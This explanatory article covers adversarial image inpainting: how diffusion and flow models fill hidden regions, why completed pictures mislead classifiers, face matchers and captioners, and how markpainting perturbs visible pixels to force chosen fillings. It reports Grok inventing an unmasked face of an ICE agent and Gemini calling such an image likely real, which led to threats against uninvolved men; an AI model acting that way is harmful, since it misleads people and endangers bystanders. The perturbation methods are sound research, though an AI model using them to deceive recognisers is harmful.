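# Adversarial image inpainting: how filling in hidden parts of a picture can mislead recognition systems

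## How image completion works and where it meets recognition

Image inpainting, or image completion, generates the pixels of a missing or hidden part of a picture from the rest of it. The term comes from painting conservation, where restorers fill damaged patches of a canvas so that the work looks whole. People now use inpainting software to repair scratches in photographs, remove strangers from holiday pictures, extend a scene past its frame or change someone's jacket. Sometimes the result then goes to a recognition program, such as a classifier that names what is in the picture or a matcher that compares a face with a passport photo. Adversarial image inpainting means deliberately filling in the picture so that the recognition program gives a wrong answer.

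A completion starts from a picture $x$ and a mask $M$. The mask is a map of the picture with 1 at every pixel in the region to fill and 0 elsewhere, and the visible pixels outside it are the context. The completed image is

$$\hat{x} = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot G\big((1-M)\odot x,\ M,\ z,\ p\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel, so $(1-M)\odot x$ is the picture with the hole blanked out. $G$ is the completion model. It takes the blanked picture, the mask, some random noise $z$ and an optional text prompt $p$ ("a wooden bench"), and it produces a full frame. Multiplying that frame by $M$ keeps only the part inside the hole, and the first term pastes the original context back around it. Nothing from inside the hole reaches $G$. Whatever appears there comes from the context, the noise, the prompt and the patterns that training left in the model's weights. (Many papers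 flip the mask, with 1 for the visible part. Their formulas look different but describe the same operation.)

### From copied texture to sampled content

Early digital inpainting involved no learning. *Region Filling and Object Removal by Exemplar-Based Image Inpainting* (Criminisi, Pérez and Toyama, 2004) describes a method that fills a hole by copying small squares from elsewhere in the picture. The program picks a square on the edge of the hole, by default 9 × 9 pixels, compares its known part with squares in the visible region, and fills the rest from the one with the smallest sum of squared differences. It gives priority to places where a strong line runs into the hole and most of the surrounding pixels are original, so that a horizon continues straight across the gap. Each pixel also has a confidence value, which starts at 1 for original pixels and falls towards the middle of the hole,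 whereas pictures from newer models come without a map of such values.

Copying can fail when the pixels near the hole don't indicate what it hides. *Markpainting* (Khachaturov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a squirrel whose eye lies in the hole. The nearby pixels suggest more fur, and only the pose of the whole animal suggests an eye.

Pathak, Krähenbühl and colleagues (2016), in *Context Encoders*, trained a neural network to fill in regions cut from pictures and scored it on how closely its output matched the missing content. Many fillings can fit the same context, so this scoring led to blurry results. If half of the similar training pictures have a dark window in that spot and half have a pale wall, a grey average of the two gives the lowest squared error. The researchers therefore added a second network that learns to tell real pictures from generated ones, and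 rewarded the first when the second mistook its output for real. The results became much sharper because the network now had to produce one plausible filling instead of an average. (The "adversarial loss" refers to this training contest, not to an attack.) They also got better results without any random input, so the same hole always received the same filling.

Diffusion and flow models put the randomness back. They draw one sample from the many plausible fillings, and a new draw of $z$ gives a different one. Moufad, Bagheri Shouraki and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Zero-Shot Inpainting with Decoupled Diffusion Guidance*, write the target as a posterior distribution,

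$$\pi(x \mid y) \propto \ell(y \mid x)\, p_0(x)$$

where $y$ is the context, $p_0(x)$ is how probable a picture is among natural images, and $\ell(y \mid x)$ is how well that picture agrees with the visible pixels. The true content of the scene appears nowhere in this expression. A filling can score highly on both terms and still be false.

### How a diffusion model fills a hole

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, a program mixes a clean picture $x_0$ with random noise $z$,

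$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t z$$

and the network learns to recover the noise from the mixture. The weights $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ run from all picture to all noise as $t$ rises. To generate something new, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, each time moving to a slightly cleaner image.

A model that has never met a mask can still fill holes this way. Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues (2022), in *RePaint*, changed only the sampling loop:

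1. Start with random noise over the whole frame.
2. Run the network on the frame to get a slightly cleaner version, $x^{\text{model}}_{t-1}$.
3. Take the real photograph and add noise to it until it reaches the same noise level, $x^{\text{photo}}_{t-1}$.
4. Merge the two by the mask: $x_{t-1} = (1-M)\odot x^{\text{photo}}_{t-1} + M\odot x^{\text{model}}_{t-1}$.
5. Go back to step 2 with the merged frame, until no noise remains.

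At the last level, step 3 adds no noise, so the context comes back unchanged. *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026) makes this point about the same algorithm, which it applies to dead regions of a particle detector.

Step 3 of the plain loop doesn't account for what the model has painted so far, so the two parts of the merged frame don't quite match. In one test, the model filled a hole in a picture of a dog with fur that matched the surrounding texture but didn't belong there. *RePaint* addresses this by adding noise back to the merged frame and denoising it again, up to ten times. On 32 ImageNet pictures, using four times the computation for this repetition cut LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, from 0.168 to 0.134. Using the same computation for smaller denoising steps only reduced it to 0.161.

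The network receives the whole image in every pass, which lets it match the filled area to its surroundings. It also means that changing visible pixels, even ones far from the hole, can alter what the network fills in.

The alternative is to train a model for inpainting. *BrushNet* (2024) describes Stable Diffusion Inpainting as taking the mask and the blanked picture as extra inputs alongside the noisy working image. The same paper reports that the merging approach works in simple cases but loses coherence when the mask, picture or prompt is complicated. Moufad and colleagues, however, steered an unmodified Stable Diffusion 3.5 during sampling and got better results than a related model fine-tuned for image editing.

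Flow models, the other current family, use the same mixing formula with straight-line weights, $\alpha_t = 1-t$ and $\sigma_t = t$. The network learns the direction from picture to noise, $z - x_0$, and sampling follows that direction backwards from $t=1$ to $t=0$. Since $z - x_0 = (x_t - x_0)/t$, a network that predicts the direction also gives an estimate of the clean picture, and vice versa. *The Generation Phases of Flow Matching* (2025) uses this equivalence to fill holes with flow models. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), which studies how to align inpainters with people's preferences, tests one model from each family, BrushNet for diffusion and FLUX.1 Fill for flow, so that its conclusions hold more generally. The German company Black Forest Labs built FLUX.1 Fill to edit masked regions or extend a picture past its borders.

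In Stable Diffusion and FLUX, an autoencoder first compresses the picture, sampling happens in the compressed version, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. This round trip loses information even when nobody edits the picture. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) reports a signal-to-noise ratio of 31.1 decibels for the FLUX autoencoder and 25.0 for an older Stable Diffusion one, measured on 4,096 ImageNet pictures. On the usual 0 to 255 scale, those ratios correspond to typical errors of roughly 7 and 14 levels per pixel value. The context therefore stays fixed only if the software pastes the original pixels back after decoding, as the first term of the completion formula does.

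### Editors that take an instruction and no mask

FLUX.1 Kontext edits pictures without a mask. The user supplies a picture and a sentence, and the model converts the picture into a sequence of tokens (short lists of numbers, each standing for a patch). The network processes these tokens together with the text and the noisy tokens of the image it is generating, then produces a whole new picture. In one demonstration by Batifol and colleagues, the instruction is "remove the thing from her face". The model has to identify which pixels the thing covers, then generate the skin and features behind it.

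In the notation above, this is $\hat{x} = G(x, z, p)$, which no longer has a mask or the term that kept the context unchanged. The editor generates the entire output, including the parts that look untouched. Its input also shows the object covering the hidden region, where the mask would have left a blank area.

Users have been frustrated by the difficulty of changing one element without affecting everything else, according to PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing* (2026), which adds that complex pictures could still need manual inspection after the September update. Explicit edit regions have since been returning. OpenAI's November release, Images 2.6, lets developers mark where a change should go, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). OpenAI's users create about 4 billion images a week,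 though that figure does not separate edits from new pictures. Black Forest Labs now lists Kontext among its older models. Releasebot's *Black Forest Labs Release Notes* (2026) record that its FLUX 3.1 Image, released on December 3, 2026, accepts a brushed mask and leaves everything outside it intact, and that the smaller FLUX 3 Image Klein has an option to restore unedited regions exactly. Both features bring back the $(1-M)\odot x$ term in some form.

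### Recognisers and adversarial examples

A recogniser $f$ turns an image into an answer. A classifier scores every class and reports the one with the highest score. An object detector draws boxes around objects and labels them. A face matcher converts each face into an embedding, a list of numbers, and reports a match when two embeddings are close enough. A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and replies in words. By default, none of these systems receives the mask, so they process generated and photographed pixels the same way.

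An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately computed change that makes a model's output go wrong. Khachaturov and colleagues date the discovery to 2013 and credit two separate teams, led by Szegedy and Biggio. For a classifier with the correct label $y$ and a loss $L$ that measures how wrong the answer is, the attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to } |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel value } i$$

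The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the most that any pixel value may change. The usual way to find $\delta$ uses the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each pixel value, the direction and rate at which a small change would raise the loss. The attacker moves every value a small step $s$ in the harmful direction, trims anything over budget, and repeats:

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta + s\cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x+\delta), y)\big)\Big)$$

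To get a particular wrong answer, the attacker replaces $y$ with that answer and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Each change can be too small to see because the effects of many changes add up. A 256 × 256 colour picture holds 196,608 values, and to a first approximation the loss rises by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values.

All this assumes white-box access, meaning the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. Khachaturov and colleagues list two ways to attack a model under this limit: compute the attack on a different model and hope that it transfers, or estimate gradients from the labels and confidence scores the target model returns. For completion models, the type of access depends partly on the product. Anyone can download the weights of FLUX 3 Image Klein,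 while OpenAI's image models are available only through its apps and programming interface.

The same gradient method works on $f$, $G$ or the two in series. In principle, an attacker can write a loss on the recogniser's answer $f(\hat{x})$ and trace its gradient back through the completion model to the visible pixels. In practice, this takes a lot of computation. Batifol and colleagues put ordinary flow sampling at 50 to 250 network evaluations per picture, and an exact gradient has to pass back through every one. Distilled models need far fewer steps, which reduces the computation for attackers as well as customers.

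### A false picture or a false reading

When a system completes an image and then misjudges the scene, the fault can lie in the picture or in the reading of it.

Xu, Zhang and Shi (2023), in *Amodal Completion via Progressive Mixed Context Diffusion*, found that when a diffusion inpainter is used to remove a hand from a photograph and complete the cup it was holding, it often paints a different hand in the hole, because cups in photographs rarely appear without support. If a detector then reports the new hand, the mistake is a completion error, meaning that the recogniser reads the completed image correctly but the image shows something that was not in the scene.

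Now suppose the model fills the hole properly, with the rest of the cup and a bit of table, and someone then shifts each filled pixel by a few intensity levels along a classifier's gradient. A person still sees a cup on a table, but the classifier labels the image "toaster". This is a recognition error because the label differs from what a person sees in the completed image.

The two errors need different checks. A person can easily catch the toaster by comparing the recogniser's answer with the completed picture. That comparison will not catch the invented hand, because the completed picture does show a hand. Catching it requires the uncovered scene or another photograph. Hardening the recogniser against adversarial examples does not help with the hand either.

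Better completion models will not eliminate completion errors, because some of the error comes from sampling itself. If the context leaves two possibilities open, at 70% and 30%, a perfect sampler paints them in those proportions and disagrees with the scene 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A cruder program that always paints the likelier one is wrong only 30% of the time. *RePaint* hints at this gap between realism and truth. When only the central sixteenth of a face photograph was visible, people judged RePaint's fillings more realistic than those of LaMa, a rival inpainter, in about three votes out of four, but LaMa's were closer to the real photograph by LPIPS. Lugmayr and colleagues argue that LPIPS is the wrong measure when a model is free to invent. That is fair for picture editing, but distance from the original matters when a system treats the filling as evidence.

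### Where someone can interfere

Each input to the completion formula gives someone a handle on the result, and different people can reach each one.

The widest group of people can alter the visible pixels, $(1-M)\odot x$. It includes anyone who takes, publishes or uploads the picture and, to some extent, anyone who stands in front of the camera. They don't need access to the inpainting system, although white-box access to a similar model helps. Markpainting perturbs these visible pixels so that the inpainter fills the hole with content the attacker chose.

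Whoever runs the model, whether a service operator or anyone with downloaded weights, controls the noise $z$ and the sampling loop. This allows them to use classifier guidance, which adds a classifier's gradient to each step so that the filling drifts towards a chosen class. A customer of a hosted service usually cannot edit the loop, but can request fifty fillings and submit the one that gets the desired answer from the recognition system, which requires no gradients.

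Anyone who trains, fine-tunes or redistributes the model controls the weights of $G$ and could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input pattern triggers. Many people modify and share open models. Black Forest Labs, for example, publishes a base version of Klein specifically for others to fine-tune, and a team that uses someone's adapted copy can rely only on that person's account of what went into it.

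In an editing app, the user chooses the mask and the prompt. The mask determines which parts of the picture the system discards before it fills anything in, so a user can remove an object by covering it. In an automatic pipeline, another model may produce the mask. Xu and colleagues use segmentation and depth models to identify which objects stand in front of the one of interest, and the inpainter then replaces those objects. An attacker who fools the segmentation model could therefore move the masked region without attacking the inpainter.

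Research on these openings is scattered across fields with different goals, and most studies test only one or two steps of the process. Lugmayr and colleagues asked whether fillings look real. Khachaturov and colleagues attacked the inpainter and measured how far its output moved towards a target picture, so their result applies to $G$ and not to any recogniser that might process the output. Two other studies used a recognition model after the completion, but neither included an attacker. Xu and colleagues used segmentation to judge whether an object was whole, and Batifol and colleagues ran a face-embedding model over edited portraits to measure how much the faces had changed. Few papers follow a manipulation through a completion to a recogniser's wrong answer.

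## Misrecognition without an attacker: plausible fillings that are false

Filling in the hidden part of a picture adds visible detail but no information about what was hidden.

Imagine two street scenes that look identical everywhere outside the mask. Behind the mask, one has a dog and the other has a litter bin. The completion model receives the same input for both, so with the same noise it paints the same filling in both. Nobody can use that filling to tell the dog from the bin. In symbols, let $H$ be the hidden content, $C$ the context together with the mask, and $F$ the filling. The model computes $F$ from $C$ and from random numbers that have nothing to do with $H$, so

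$$P(H \mid C, F) = P(H \mid C)$$

This follows from the data processing inequality, $I(H;F) \le I(H;C)$, where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove a version for recognition in which the best possible classifier, choosing between two classes, makes at least as many errors on processed input as on the original. If a pipeline keeps the context intact and passes on the mask, the two error rates are equal, because the classifier can ignore the filling. If it passes on only the completed picture, the classifier may do worse, because it no longer has a record of which pixels came from the camera.

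Training doesn't change this. A model trained on millions of photographs can guess much better than one trained on a hundred, but it has learned how scenes usually look, and $P(H \mid C)$ already represents the best guess anyone could make from the context with perfect knowledge of that.

A model can still receive real information about the hidden part from other sources. Someone who saw the original might describe it in the prompt, and some face completion models take a second photograph of the same person. An editing model that works without a mask also receives the image of the covering object, and a cloth over someone's face shows a little of the jaw beneath it. All of this is extra context, and the same limit applies to the enlarged context.

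So why does anyone complete or clean up a picture before recognition? Turgeman and Tirer's answer is that real classifiers are not the best possible ones. They study two classes of points in $d$ dimensions and a classifier that estimates each class's average from $N$ examples, then assigns a new point to the nearer average. Its error rate is approximately

$$Q\left(\frac{\sqrt{S}}{\sqrt{1+\left(\frac{d}{2S}+1\right)\frac{1}{N}+\frac{d}{4S}\cdot\frac{1}{N^2}}}\right)$$

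where $S$ measures how far apart the classes are relative to the noise, and $Q(t)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. With $S=4$, $N=10$ and $d=1000$, this gives an error rate of about 30%. Squeezing the data into 100 dimensions, while keeping the direction that separates the classes, brings it down to about 10%. A perfect classifier would be wrong 2.3% of the time with or without the squeezing. The processing added nothing about the point in question, but it removed clutter that the classifier had too few examples to learn to ignore.

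The case closest to image completion is an easier one that Turgeman and Tirer set aside as obvious. A fixed classifier will usually perform better on unfamiliar input if processing makes that input look more like its training data. For example, a face matcher trained on uncovered faces may perform better on a face with invented eyes than on one with sunglasses.

### A confident answer to a 70/30 question

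Suppose a traffic camera photographs someone riding past behind a parked van. The rider's helmet and shoulders show above the roof, but the van hides what they are riding. Among all scenes that look the same outside the area the van covers, 70% contain a bicycle and 30% contain a moped. The completion model removes the van and fills in a sharply detailed bicycle, with spokes, a chain and a shadow that falls the right way. A classifier then labels the vehicle a bicycle with 98% confidence.

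The chance that the rider was on a bicycle is still 70%. The classifier learned to treat crisp spokes as strong evidence of a bicycle because, in the ordinary photographs it was trained on, they come from real wheels. In this picture, the completion model generated the spokes, and it would have done so even if the van had been hiding a moped.

A 70/30 split has 0.88 bits of uncertainty and a 98/2 split has 0.14, so the system appears to have gained 0.74 bits of information about the vehicle with no new observation of what is behind the van.

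If the moped was really there, this is a completion error. Engineers often correct overconfident classifiers by adjusting their scores until answers given with 98% confidence are right 98% of the time. Here they would need to make that adjustment using completed pictures whose true contents they know. Using real photographs won't help, because the classifier's scores may already be accurate on those.

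The false confidence matters most when a confidence threshold determines what happens next. Suppose a person checks every classification below 90%. If a classifier used only the visible part of a picture and assigned "bicycle" 70%, a person would check the result. After completion, the classifier's confidence is above the threshold, so the same picture is accepted without review. If the inpainting model always paints the likelier vehicle, about 30 out of 100 such pictures will be mopeds recorded as bicycles.

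Drawing many fillings can show the operator the uncertainty that a single filling hides. If the model's proportions match the world's, 50 samples should contain roughly 35 bicycles and 15 mopeds. The samples provide no further evidence about what this particular rider is riding.

More realistic completion tends to make the problem worse. In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) prove that a restoration with perfect realism carries at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the problem. In their simplest case, a single hidden number is estimated from a noisy measurement. The best estimate is an average, with error variance $v$. Averages vary less than real values, so a restorer must add random variation of the same size $v$ to make its output look real, which brings the total error variance to $2v$. The rider example shows the same doubling. With a bicycle coded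 as 1 and a moped as 0, always answering 0.7 gives a mean squared error of 0.21, half the 0.42 of a perfect sampler. When Cohen and colleagues compared inpainting programs, the more realistic ones also invented more. They didn't run a recogniser on the results, but a human viewer can more easily tell that a grey smear is a guess than that a sharp bicycle is.

### Faces: some help, within limits

In an early test, completing covered faces before recognition often helped. Mathai, Masi and AbdAlmageed (2019), in *Does Generative Face Completion Help Face Recognition?*, drew three-dimensional sunglasses, hands, microphones and caps onto photographs of faces, then used a completion network to remove them. Two face matchers, neither specially trained for covered faces, judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. With nothing added to the faces, they were right 99.28% and 98.25%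 of the time.

| Object on the face | ResFace101, covered | ResFace101, completed | VGGFace2, covered | VGGFace2, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microphone | 98.85% | 99.08% | 97.68% | 97.87% |
| Hands | 96.05% | 97.23% | 93.10% | 95.53% |
| Sunglasses | 96.95% | 97.47% | 92.88% | 95.12% |
| Cap | 95.25% | 93.62% | 91.82% | 92.37% |

Caps were the exception. One matcher got worse after completion, and the other improved only slightly. Mathai and colleagues suggest that the training masks may not have suited objects at the edge of the face, or that too much of the face was missing.

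In a harder test, the matcher searched a list of known people, and half the faces belonged to strangers. At a setting that let through 1% of strangers, ResFace101 found the right person 82.7% of the time with bare faces and 41.8% with sunglasses. The best completion network raised the sunglasses figure to 57.8%, so about three-fifths of the loss remained.

None of this contradicts the information argument. The completed faces had eyes that suited the rest of the face, not the people's own eyes, and the gain probably came from removing an object that the matchers handled badly. The conditions also favored the method, because the software had drawn each object, so the exact pixels to replace were known.

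*Restore What Matters* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found much less benefit on long-distance video blurred by moving air, where restoration made little difference on average. Deblurring differs from filling a hole because some trace of every part of the face reaches the camera, but a restoration network also supplies detail from its training. Restoring the video before matching raised the share of genuine pairs that the matcher accepted from 62.6% to 63.5%, at a setting that accepted 0.1% of false pairs. The share of searches that put the right person in the top 20 fell from 87.2% to 86.5%. In searches that also had to reject strangers, the miss rate rose from 51.2% to 51.6%.

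Results for individual faces changed more. One restored face was clearly sharper than the original, yet its similarity score with the right person dropped. Another looked about the same as before but fell far down the list of matches. Guo and colleagues blame assumptions that restoration networks learn in training, such as that faces are symmetrical and have features in typical places. A face that doesn't fit these assumptions comes out looking more typical.

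When the researchers tuned the restorer only to improve matching, picture quality fell from a signal-to-noise ratio of 31.9 decibels to 15.7, but the matching results barely changed. Their full system trained restoration and recognition together and skipped restoration where it was unlikely to help. It cut the miss rate to 49.9%, and its pictures had practically the same measured quality as the original restorer's.

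A separate comparison in the same work suggests that restoration was making up for a lack of poor-quality footage in the matcher's training. For a matcher trained only on ordinary faces with the standard variations, restoration raised top-20 accuracy from 65.1% to 67.2%. Adding poor-quality footage to the training raised accuracy to 73.9% without restoration, and restoration then added only 0.6 points. This fits Turgeman and Tirer's account, in which processing makes up for what a classifier hasn't learned.

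### Captions that follow the filling

Vision-language models can be misled in the same way. In *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?*, Yashwante, Abrahamyan and colleagues (2026) damaged part of a picture, filled it in with a version of Stable Diffusion, and gave the original and the completed picture to the same captioning model. In their examples, the caption "a man in a blue shirt" became "a woman in a blue shirt", and a blue and white plane became "a blue truck with a tail".

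Their main test used 4,000 Flickr photographs, three versions of Stable Diffusion and three captioning models (BLIP, LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL). In some runs, the researchers blanked out the centre of the picture. In others, they blurred it or reduced it to a crude four-colour patch, which left Stable Diffusion some of the original to work from. They then measured how close each caption was in meaning to captions people had written for the original photograph.

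When the centre was blanked out, similarity fell by 2.8% to 4.6% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, depending on the captioning model, by 0.6% to 3.0% for version 2, and by 17.9% to 29.5% for version 3. Scores for exact wording fell more. LLaVA's score for matching runs of up to four words dropped by 15.7% with version 1.5, 11.7% with version 2 and 53.0% with version 3.

The large drops are poor evidence about plausible fillings, because version 3 produced the worst pictures in that test, with more than twice the squared error of the other two. The team had run it at reduced strength because higher settings either painted over much of the photograph or left the hole blank. On a second set of 2,000 pictures, where the mask covered the object that the caption had to describe, version 3's fillings of blanked-out regions were the best of the three, and so were the captions that followed.

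The small drops, however, probably understate the problem. For the Flickr pictures, the researchers prompted the inpainter with the original photographs' captions, then scored the new captions against human captions of the same photographs. A prompt that mentions a man in a red jacket gives the model a description of what was behind the mask. Few real pipelines would have such a description.

Across the nine combinations of model and damage, caption quality fell as average squared error rose, with correlations between −0.91 and −0.95. These correlations are based on only nine averages, one of them far from the rest. A working system could not use squared error to catch a bad filling, because calculating it requires the original picture.

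The scoring also mixes completion errors with recognition errors. A caption loses points whether it accurately describes a woman the filling invented or misdescribes a man the filling restored well. In a separate vision model, attention changed most inside the filled region and stayed fairly stable outside it, which hints that the filling was responsible. Captions for chest X-rays, by contrast, stayed almost the same regardless of the filling's quality, because they were repetitive and described the general anatomy. An unchanged caption therefore does not prove that the filling is accurate.

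### The unmasked agent in Minneapolis

On January 7, 2026, an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. In videos of the scene, a mask covered the lower half of his face. Users of the social network X uploaded frames and asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to remove the mask. Grok returned pictures of a man with a complete face.

Duke (2026), in *Photos Of Unmasked ICE Agent Involved In Renee Nicole Good Shooting*, traced the pictures to screenshots of a video and found no footage of the agent unmasked. Several versions circulated, and PolitiFact's *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* describes one in which the man was smiling. According to Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* (2026), a single post drew more than a million views, and Google's Gemini told a reporter that one of the images was likely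 a real photograph.

Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said that with half the face hidden, neither AI nor any other technique could accurately reconstruct the person's identity (Associated Press, *Minneapolis shooting prompts spread of misrepresented and fabricated images online*, 2026). News organisations soon identified the agent, and his face did not match the original generated picture (Minnesota Star Tribune, *AI image of Alex Pretti’s killing is the latest altered photo*).

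By then a wrong name was circulating with the picture. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) describes how the name led people to at least two uninvolved men, the owner of a gun shop in another state and the head of a newspaper. The shop owner received threats against himself and his family, and Meta removed his personal Facebook account and rejected his appeal. Thousands of hostile posts targeted the newspaper executive, including one that urged people to find his address.

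The Associated Press and NPR both describe the origin of the name as unclear, so it is hard to say how much of this the pictures caused. According to Hillis (2026), writing for the fact-checking site Misbar, the disinformation researcher Renée DiResta thought users had probably put the generated face into a reverse image search, which returned the name. Gizmodo likewise wrote that people appeared to be running the pictures through facial recognition, but also suggested that the name might have started with the newspaper executive. Neither account includes a search result.

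According to PolitiFact, the shop owner resembles the generated face, although he pointed out that he has 20 inches of hair. The resemblance fits the search explanation, but people who already had the name could also have looked him up and taken the resemblance as confirmation. The reports connect the newspaper executive to the case only through his name, so the name was enough to bring him abuse, wherever the name came from. The pictures may have made it more convincing.

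If DiResta is right, a false filling led to a false identification without anyone tampering with either system. The search tool may have worked as intended by finding a man who looked like the face it received. If so, the mistake was in the picture and in the decision to search with it. Gizmodo describes an earlier case, after the shooting of Charlie Kirk, in which people used AI tools on security camera images to see the suspect without sunglasses. Some were confused when the mugshot came out because it looked nothing like the altered pictures.

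## Changing the visible pixels so that the model fills the gap wrongly

Someone who can alter the visible pixels can influence what the model fills in, sometimes precisely enough to choose what appears in the gap. The Minneapolis video yielded a false face without any such tampering.

### Markpainting

Khachaturov and colleagues worked out how to do this in 2021, using six inpainters, none of them a diffusion model. They start with a picture $x$, a mask $M$ and a target picture $T$ that shows what they want to appear in the hole. In one demonstration, $x$ is a black-and-white cartoon containing a blank canvas, and $T$ is the same cartoon with the Mona Lisa on the canvas. They then look for a perturbation $\eta$ of the visible pixels that makes the completed picture resemble $T$:

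$$\min_{\eta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{mark}}\Big(G\big((1-M)\odot(x+\eta),\,M\big),\ T\Big)\quad\text{subject to } |\eta_i|\le\varepsilon$$

The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mark}}(\hat{x},T)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{VGG}}(\hat{x},T)+4\cdot\text{MSE}(\hat{x},T)$$

The first part is a perceptual loss, which runs both pictures through VGG, an image recognition network, and compares the network's internal responses. These capture shapes and textures that squared error can miss. The second part is the mean squared error between the pixel values, which penalises large differences in colour. The researchers chose the weight of 4 by experiment.

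The search is the gradient loop from ordinary adversarial examples, with a new loss to lower and one restriction:

$$x \leftarrow x - s\,(1-M)\odot\text{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{mark}})$$

The factor $(1-M)$ keeps the changes outside the hole, because the inpainter would discard any changes inside it. To attack several models at once, the program adds up the steps computed for each.

For the main test, the team took 16 photographs of places, masked 5%, 10% or 20% of each, and tried to make the model fill the gap with solid red, green or blue. They used a step of $\varepsilon/50$ and 100 repetitions. The table gives the average loss between the filling and the target, so lower numbers mean a closer match.

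| Inpainter | No perturbation | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RN | 0.473 | 0.203 | 0.067 |
| EdgeConnect | 0.422 | 0.216 | 0.089 |
| RFR | 0.433 | 0.310 | 0.143 |
| CRFILL | 0.796 | 0.509 | 0.159 |
| Generative | 0.755 | 0.623 | 0.466 |
| GMCNN | 0.721 | 0.579 | 0.533 |

At the largest budget, the loss fell by 86% for RN and 79% for EdgeConnect, but by only 38% for Generative. Khachaturov and colleagues found that changes within a budget of 0.05 were usually invisible, and at that level RN's loss had already fallen by more than half. A budget of 0.3 brings the result closer to the target but no longer hides the change.

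The attack changed GMCNN's fillings a great deal but did not move them towards the target. At $\varepsilon=0.3$, their squared error relative to the model's normal output had risen from zero to 0.993, and their squared error relative to the target had also risen, from 1.136 to 1.457.

Green was the hardest colour to force the models to paint and blue the easiest, possibly because the photographs contained little green. Complex shapes were also hard, as were outlines that didn't continue naturally from the edge of the hole. Faces were easier to force when the models had been trained on faces. In one demonstration, which used a budget of 0.1 and no face matcher, the team masked Vladimir Putin's face in a photograph and gave the same perturbed picture to six inpainters. All six filled the gap with features of Barack Obama. Without the perturbation, they filled it with the surrounding colours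 and no facial detail.

The basic method assumes that the attacker knows the mask. When someone else will choose it, the program can minimise the average loss over many masks:

$$\min_{\eta}\ \mathbb{E}_{M}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{mark}}\Big(G\big((1-M)\odot(x+\eta),\,M\big),\ T\Big)\Big]$$

The markpainting method of Khachaturov and colleagues generates a set of random rectangles, each covering 1% to 10% of the picture, then picks one at each step and changes the pixels outside it. It also multiplies each change by random numbers between 0 and 1, which helped with masks that weren't in the set. The idea, called expectation over transformation, comes from work on physical objects designed to fool a classifier from many angles and in different light. The method took 1,500 steps. Its results depended heavily on the inpainter and the picture, and Khachaturov and colleagues left the reasons for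 later work.

### Why the whole picture gives an attacker leverage

For the squirrel with the hidden eye, EdgeConnect's strong gradients lay partly around the eye and partly across the rest of the image. An attacker can therefore scatter small changes everywhere instead of making conspicuous ones beside the hole.

The older copying programs give an attacker much less to work with. Altered pixels might make such a program copy a different square, but they could not make it paint the Mona Lisa on a blank canvas. Of the six inpainters tested, the two that were hardest to steer, Generative and GMCNN, both date from 2018, and the other four are newer. This also suggests that newer programs are easier to steer, but only weakly, because there were just six models and they were trained on different photographs.

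An attacker without the target model needs a perturbation that transfers from another model, and markpainting perturbations usually didn't. They transferred to some extent between models with the same design, and between RN and CRFILL, which were trained on the same photo collection. But results varied so much from picture to picture that the averages are not very informative, and a bigger budget barely helped. An attacker who has all the candidate models can avoid this problem by attacking them together. With 500 steps and a budget of 0.3, one perturbed version of each picture reduced the loss to 0.087 for RN, 0.145 for EdgeConnect and 0.445 for Generative, not far from what separate attacks achieved.

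Ordinary image processing also weakens the effect. Markpainting mostly changes fine detail, which JPEG compression and blurring remove. In a test on a single picture, JPEG compression, blurring, a low-pass filter, and changes to brightness and contrast all significantly reduced the match with the target. The low-pass filter had the drawback of also changing what the inpainter would have painted without markpainting.

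### The same method as protection

Khachaturov and colleagues intended defensive uses. If the target is the original picture with its watermark, an inpainter used to remove the watermark paints it back in. They demonstrated this on a van Gogh seascape with a budget of 0.3. A news agency could also publish a photograph of a crowd with pure red as the target and random masks in the search, so that anyone who erased a person would get a red patch.

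Most work on diffusion models has studied perturbation as a defense, in which the owner of a photo alters its pixels so that other people's edits fail. These studies are still useful for judging attacks, because an attacker would change the visible pixels in the same way.

Diffusion models make the search harder. The owner doesn't know what prompt or random noise the other person will use, and exact gradients are expensive. PhotoGuard, published in 2023, offered two approaches. The cheap one attacks only the autoencoder that compresses the picture before sampling. Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Copying as Defense*, write its objective as

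$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert E(x+\delta)-E(x_{\text{grey}})\rVert$$

where $E$ is the encoder and $x_{\text{grey}}$ is a plain grey picture. To the rest of the system, the protected photo then looks more like a blank. The expensive approach runs the sampling process and pulls the final picture towards a chosen target, which is markpainting with a diffusion model as $G$.

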